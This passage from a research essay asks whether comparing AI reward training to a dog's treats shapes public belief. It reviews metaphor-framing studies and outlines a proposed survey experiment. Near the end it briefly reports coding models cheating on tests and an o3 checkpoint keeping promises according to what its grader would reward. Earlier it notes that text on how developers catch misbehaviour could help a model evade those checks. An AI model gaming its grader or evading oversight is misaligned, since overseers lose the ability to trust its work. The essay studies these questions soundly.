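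Transformer places most of the responsibility on AI companies, since nobody could remove all the existing stories about bad AI from the web. A developer can filter its own training text, label stories about bad AI as bad, or add stories about good AI. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and it didn't require anyone to stop writing about bad AI.

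The case for withholding text from models is stronger when the text describes how developers catch misbehaviour. Alek Westover of Redwood Research told Transformer that a model which hasn't read about security measures would have to work out how to get around them, and would be more likely to make a mistake that exposed it. An explanation of what reward does in training doesn't give a model comparable help in evading those measures.

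## Whether these comparisons change what people believe

Researchers can train copies of a language model on different documents to find out what it learns from writing about reward. Psychologists can run a similar test on people by giving two groups texts that differ in a single comparison, then asking both groups the same questions. Most of these experiments have been about politics, and the best known is about crime.

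### A beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both groups saw the same crime figures and were asked what Addison should do. Thibodeau and Boroditsky sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police, and social reform, such as better schools.

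Another 28 people had already said how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to catch the beast and cage or kill it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. If readers apply the same solutions to crime, they should favour enforcement more often when crime is described as a beast than as a virus. They did, by 74% to 56%. Someone who knows how a dog behaves around treats could likewise expect an AI system to behave that way around reward.

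In later experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky changed how readers came across the two words. The table shows how many readers favoured enforcement. In the last two rows, readers chose what to investigate instead of proposing a solution.

| Where the word appeared | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|
| In the first sentence, with related words later | 74% | 56% |
| Only in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
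| Only in a vocabulary task before the paragraph | 64% | 65% |
| Only in the first sentence (choosing what to investigate) | 40% | 22% |
| Only in the last sentence (choosing what to investigate) | 31% | 36% |

Thinking about beasts beforehand had no effect, so readers apparently have to see crime itself described as a beast. The last two rows suggest that a comparison works by shaping how readers understand what comes after it. If so, The Next Web's question "Does AI want a cookie?" may have had more influence because it came before the explanation of rewards.

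Only 3% of the students in the first experiment said the metaphor was the part of the text that influenced them most. Nearly everyone else chose the crime figures. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a follow-up, found an effect even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read. Asking newspaper readers whether a story about a dog had changed their minds about AI would therefore reveal very little about its effect.

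### One answer out of five

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that none of the original experiments had compared the beast and the virus with a neutral description of crime, so the beast might have made readers favour enforcement more, or the virus might have made them favour it less. Steen et al. added a version that began "Crime is a problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked for readers' opinions both before and after they read the text.

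Readers ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each reader's top two involved enforcement. The metaphor made no significant difference in any of the experiments. In the largest, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 when the text called crime a beast, 1.09 when it called crime a virus and 1.10 when it called crime a problem. Reading about crime had a much clearer effect, raising the average from 0.75 to 1.15 in one American experiment regardless of the metaphor. An article about AI training could also change what readers believe about AI, whether or not it compares the AI to a dog.

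In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the failure came from one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach. Both teams had counted this policy as enforcement, but its average rating on a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement fell from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014.

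Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from their own new experiment and looked only at first choices. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34.0% of people who read about a beast chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read about a virus. When they counted it as enforcement, as before, reading about a virus seemed to make people favour enforcement more. They had good grounds for the change, since they had measured how people saw the policy, but the effect is fragile because it reverses when one answer moves to another category.

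Their other new experiment avoided the problem by offering 521 people only two choices, street patrols or school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In 2011 they had described the effect of a metaphor as larger than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In this experiment the metaphor's effect was 7.6 percentage points, smaller than the 22-point gap between the parties.

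OpenAI says that training a model is "more similar" to training a dog than to ordinary programming. The hedge may not change what readers take from the comparison. In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, readers responded differently depending on whether crime was compared to a beast or a virus, but it made no difference whether the text used a metaphor or a simile.

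### Small effects in 91 studies

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with nearly 35,000 participants. It included only studies that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, which excluded the original beast and virus experiments. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations. If half the people who read the non-metaphorical message scored above a given point on a questionnaire, about 54% of those who read the metaphorical one would do so.

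The effect was 0.29 for beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, and 0.10 for attitudes, such as which policy to support. In the example, 61% of readers would be above the mark for beliefs and 54% for attitudes. There was no clear effect on what people intended to do.

Whether an AI system wants its reward is a question of belief, so the average of 0.29 is the better guide to what a comparison with treats might do. That average comes from only 23 studies, though, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.46. Whether to ban some kinds of AI is a question of attitude, so a witness who tells legislators about a dog in a treat cupboard may change what they believe about AI more than how they vote.

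Brugman and colleagues also separated metaphorical wording from metaphorical ideas. A journalist can call an election "neck and neck", or can treat it as a race without any racing words by reporting only who is ahead. The average effect was 0.04 for wording and 0.22 for ideas. The Associated Press's "hedonistic machines" is metaphorical wording. Cohen's dog and bear probably have more influence, because they offer listeners a theory of why an AI system would turn on its trainer.

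Even these modest averages may be slightly too high. Studies in journals found an effect of 0.13, while dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter found 0.05, which could mean that studies with disappointing results were harder to publish. The difference was not quite statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found a correlation of 0.07 between metaphor and attitude change, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

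People may be easier to influence about AI than about crime, since most have firm opinions about police and prisons but few have considered what a neural network wants. But people who already have a strong picture of AI from films may be harder to influence. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude in a review that the effects of framing "are not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or for others.

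### A chatbot modelled on a toddler

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, directly tested comparisons for an AI system. They told people that a travel chatbot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, and gave a fifth group no comparison. Each participant then planned a holiday with the chatbot, which was really one of five customer-support workers who didn't know which description the participant had read.

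The first of their three studies analysed data from 140 people. Before the conversation, those who expected a toddler or a teenager rated the chatbot's usability at 2.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for those who expected a professional or an executive. Afterwards, those who had expected less rated it higher, at 4.02 compared with 3.58. They were pleasantly surprised, and were also more willing to use the chatbot again.

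The comparisons also changed how warm people expected the chatbot to be. The average rating was 3.53 when it was compared to a toddler or a professional, and 2.71 when it was compared to a teenager or an executive. After the conversation, the averages were 3.64 and 3.50, and the difference was no longer significant. A brief comparison can change what people expect of an AI system, but fifteen minutes of using the system can largely undo or even reverse that change.

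A belief that chatbots want reward would be harder to correct in this way. A chatbot that wants a high grade and one that wants to help will both book a customer's flight, so the customer could use either for years without learning which it was. People who accept the comparison with a dog's treat may therefore keep the belief longer than the participants in Khadpe and colleagues' study kept theirs.

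### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people in the United States to complete the sentence "AI is like" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest groups were tools and brains, with about 10% each, and search engines, with 9%.

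About 2% of the answers (210) compared AI to animals. One person wrote that AI "works like training a dog how to do tricks", in that it is rewarded for doing well, then learns and improves. This is close to OpenAI's comparison, and the person described the training without claiming that AI wants anything. Another person compared AI to a dog that may suddenly bite, which is a reason to fear AI but doesn't involve rewards. None of the 20 groups was about game scores or dopamine.

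Few Americans think first of an animal when they explain AI. This is only weak evidence that comparing AI to animals has little influence, because people can be affected by a metaphor without remembering it. But it suggests that the comparison has not become the public's usual picture of AI, even though companies and journalists often use it.

Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score each answer for warmth, competence and human-likeness. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, but this doesn't show that more people thought AI had wants of its own. The human-likeness score depends on whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", so "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like even if the writer doesn't think AI wants anything.

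People's metaphors for AI were related to how much they trusted it. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups raised this to 15%, and adding the three scores raised it to 21%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. But someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which came first. Everyone also answered the metaphor question before the questions about trust, so writing "thief" may have lowered the rating.

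### An experiment on treats, scores and dopamine

None of these studies compared different explanations of how AI systems are trained. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap. *Like a coin spinning in the air* (Meinsma, Reijnierse and Cramer, 2026) studies metaphorical and plain explanations of quantum technology, and looks separately at people's understanding and attitudes. Separating the two would also be useful for AI, since a comparison could help readers understand a training update while misleading them about the system's motives.

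Researchers could assign people at random to one of eight short texts:

| Text | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| A passage about something else | What people believe already |
| An account of training in which a program gives each answer a "number" | The effect of reading about training at all |
| The same account, with "reward" in place of "number" | The effect of the word |
| The "reward" account, with a comparison to growers who save seed from their sweetest tomatoes | The effect of a comparison in which the learner's place goes to something without wants |
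| The "reward" account, with a comparison to a dog's treat | The effect of the treat |
| The "reward" account, with a comparison to a video game score | The effect of the score |
| The "reward" account, with a comparison to a hit of dopamine | The effect of dopamine |
| The "reward" account, with a true report of a model that cheated on its tests | The effect of evidence |

Each account of training would include the same plain description of an update. The comparison would come first, because a metaphor in the last sentence had no effect in the crime experiments. The texts should be about equally long and vivid. Thibodeau and Boroditsky warned that even replacing "beast" with "problem" changes how severe and exciting a sentence sounds. Researchers should also write several versions of each text, because the effect of a single version might come from how well it is written rather than from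 the comparison.

The questions would have to separate being trained by reward from wanting it:

1. During training, did high-scoring answers become more likely? Everyone who has read about training should say yes.
2. Does the finished system try to get high scores? Readers would answer on a seven-point scale from "certainly not" to "certainly", with "can't tell from how it was trained" in the middle.
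3. Training is over and nobody is grading the system. It knows that its old grader would have preferred a particular wrong answer to the right one. Which will it give?
4. Does the system enjoy getting a high score?
5. Does the system want power over people?

The middle of the scale is the right answer to the second question, because the method of training doesn't settle what the system wants. The third question tests whether readers mean their answers literally. People say a car "doesn't want to start" without expecting it to have plans, and a reader might say just as loosely that an AI system wants points. If the treat comparison changed answers to the second question but not the third, it would have changed how people talk more than what they expect AI to do.

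The fourth question is there because wanting can occur without feeling, and feeling without wanting, as in the research on dopamine. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) cites a survey of 2,040 people which found that people judge whether something has a mind mainly by its agency and experience. A comparison with dopamine might make AI seem to feel more without making it seem more likely to pursue a goal.

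The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. A reasonable choice is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of readers above a given mark from 50% to 58%. The four main comparisons would be "reward" against "number", and the treat, the score and dopamine each against "reward" alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, while allowing for four tests, researchers would need about 560 people per text. Steen and colleagues excluded 15% of the people who completed their largest experiment, so recruiting 660 per text, or 5,280 in all, would be safer.

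That would also be enough people to make a negative result informative. The margin of error would be about 0.12 standard deviations either way. If readers of the treat text scored only 0.05 standard deviations higher than readers of "reward" alone, the true effect would probably lie between −0.07 and 0.17, which would be evidence against any effect large enough to matter. A result of 0.12 would leave the question open, because the range would run from zero to 0.24.

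If the tomato comparison had the same effect as the treat comparison, that would also weaken the idea that treats mislead people. Nobody thinks a tomato wants to be sweet, so the dog's appetite couldn't explain the effect. If all the accounts of training, including the one with a "number", raised belief in reward-seeking equally, the cause would be the topic rather than the comparison, as seems to have been the case in Steen and colleagues' experiments.

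Studies of political metaphors suggest that comparing reward to a treat would probably have a small effect on what people believe and a smaller one on what they want governments to do. But people meet these comparisons over many years, so an experiment that found no effect from reading one paragraph couldn't rule out an effect from reading fifty. Researchers could at least ask the same people again a week later, after half of them had read that the system never receives its reward. The corrections to the drone story never raised that point, so nobody knows whether it would have changed anyone's mind.

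### Other reasons to think that AI wants reward

Random assignment would spread film fans and heavy chatbot users evenly across the texts, so their existing beliefs shouldn't distort the comparisons between groups. But if many people who read about a different topic already thought that AI wants reward, something other than the texts would have to explain that belief.

Fiction may also shape what people believe about AI. About 8% of the answers that Cheng and colleagues collected compared AI to a robot, sometimes naming the Terminator, and such answers became more common over the period. An MP at the Commons hearing also mentioned "Terminator", as did many people who shared the drone story. But fictional robots usually want power, freedom or survival, so films could explain why people think AI has goals without explaining why they think its goal is reward. The experiment should therefore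 also measure whether people think AI wants power. If comparing reward to a treat raised belief in reward-seeking but not in a desire for power, the comparison would have an effect that films probably don't.

The word "reward" may shape readers' beliefs more than any comparison to a dog does. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* notes that a metaphor can become so common that people forget it is one, which makes it a dead metaphor. "Reward" has been a dead metaphor for engineers for decades, but not for most newspaper readers. If the "reward" text had a large effect and the treat added little to it, writers who dropped the dog but kept the word would have solved only a small part of the problem.

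Regular chatbot users might be more willing than other people to believe that AI has wants, but less willing to believe that it wants a grade. A chatbot that says it is happy to help gives the impression of having wants, and *Beyond Anthropomorphism* argues that the design of these products strongly encourages people to see them as human. The paper's example is Claude's reminder that it is an AI and can make mistakes, which appears in the smallest type on the screen. But such a chatbot seems to want to help its user rather than to get a grade.

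Some people believe that AI seeks reward because they have read accurate reports of models doing so. Coding models do cheat on their tests, and the late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promises largely according to what it believed its grader would reward. Even the cheating is better evidence of reward seeking than a comparison with a dog. A reader who concludes from the o3 experiments that some models care about their grades has understood them correctly. The experiment should therefore count people as mistaken only if they conclude that a system must want reward because reward was used to train it.
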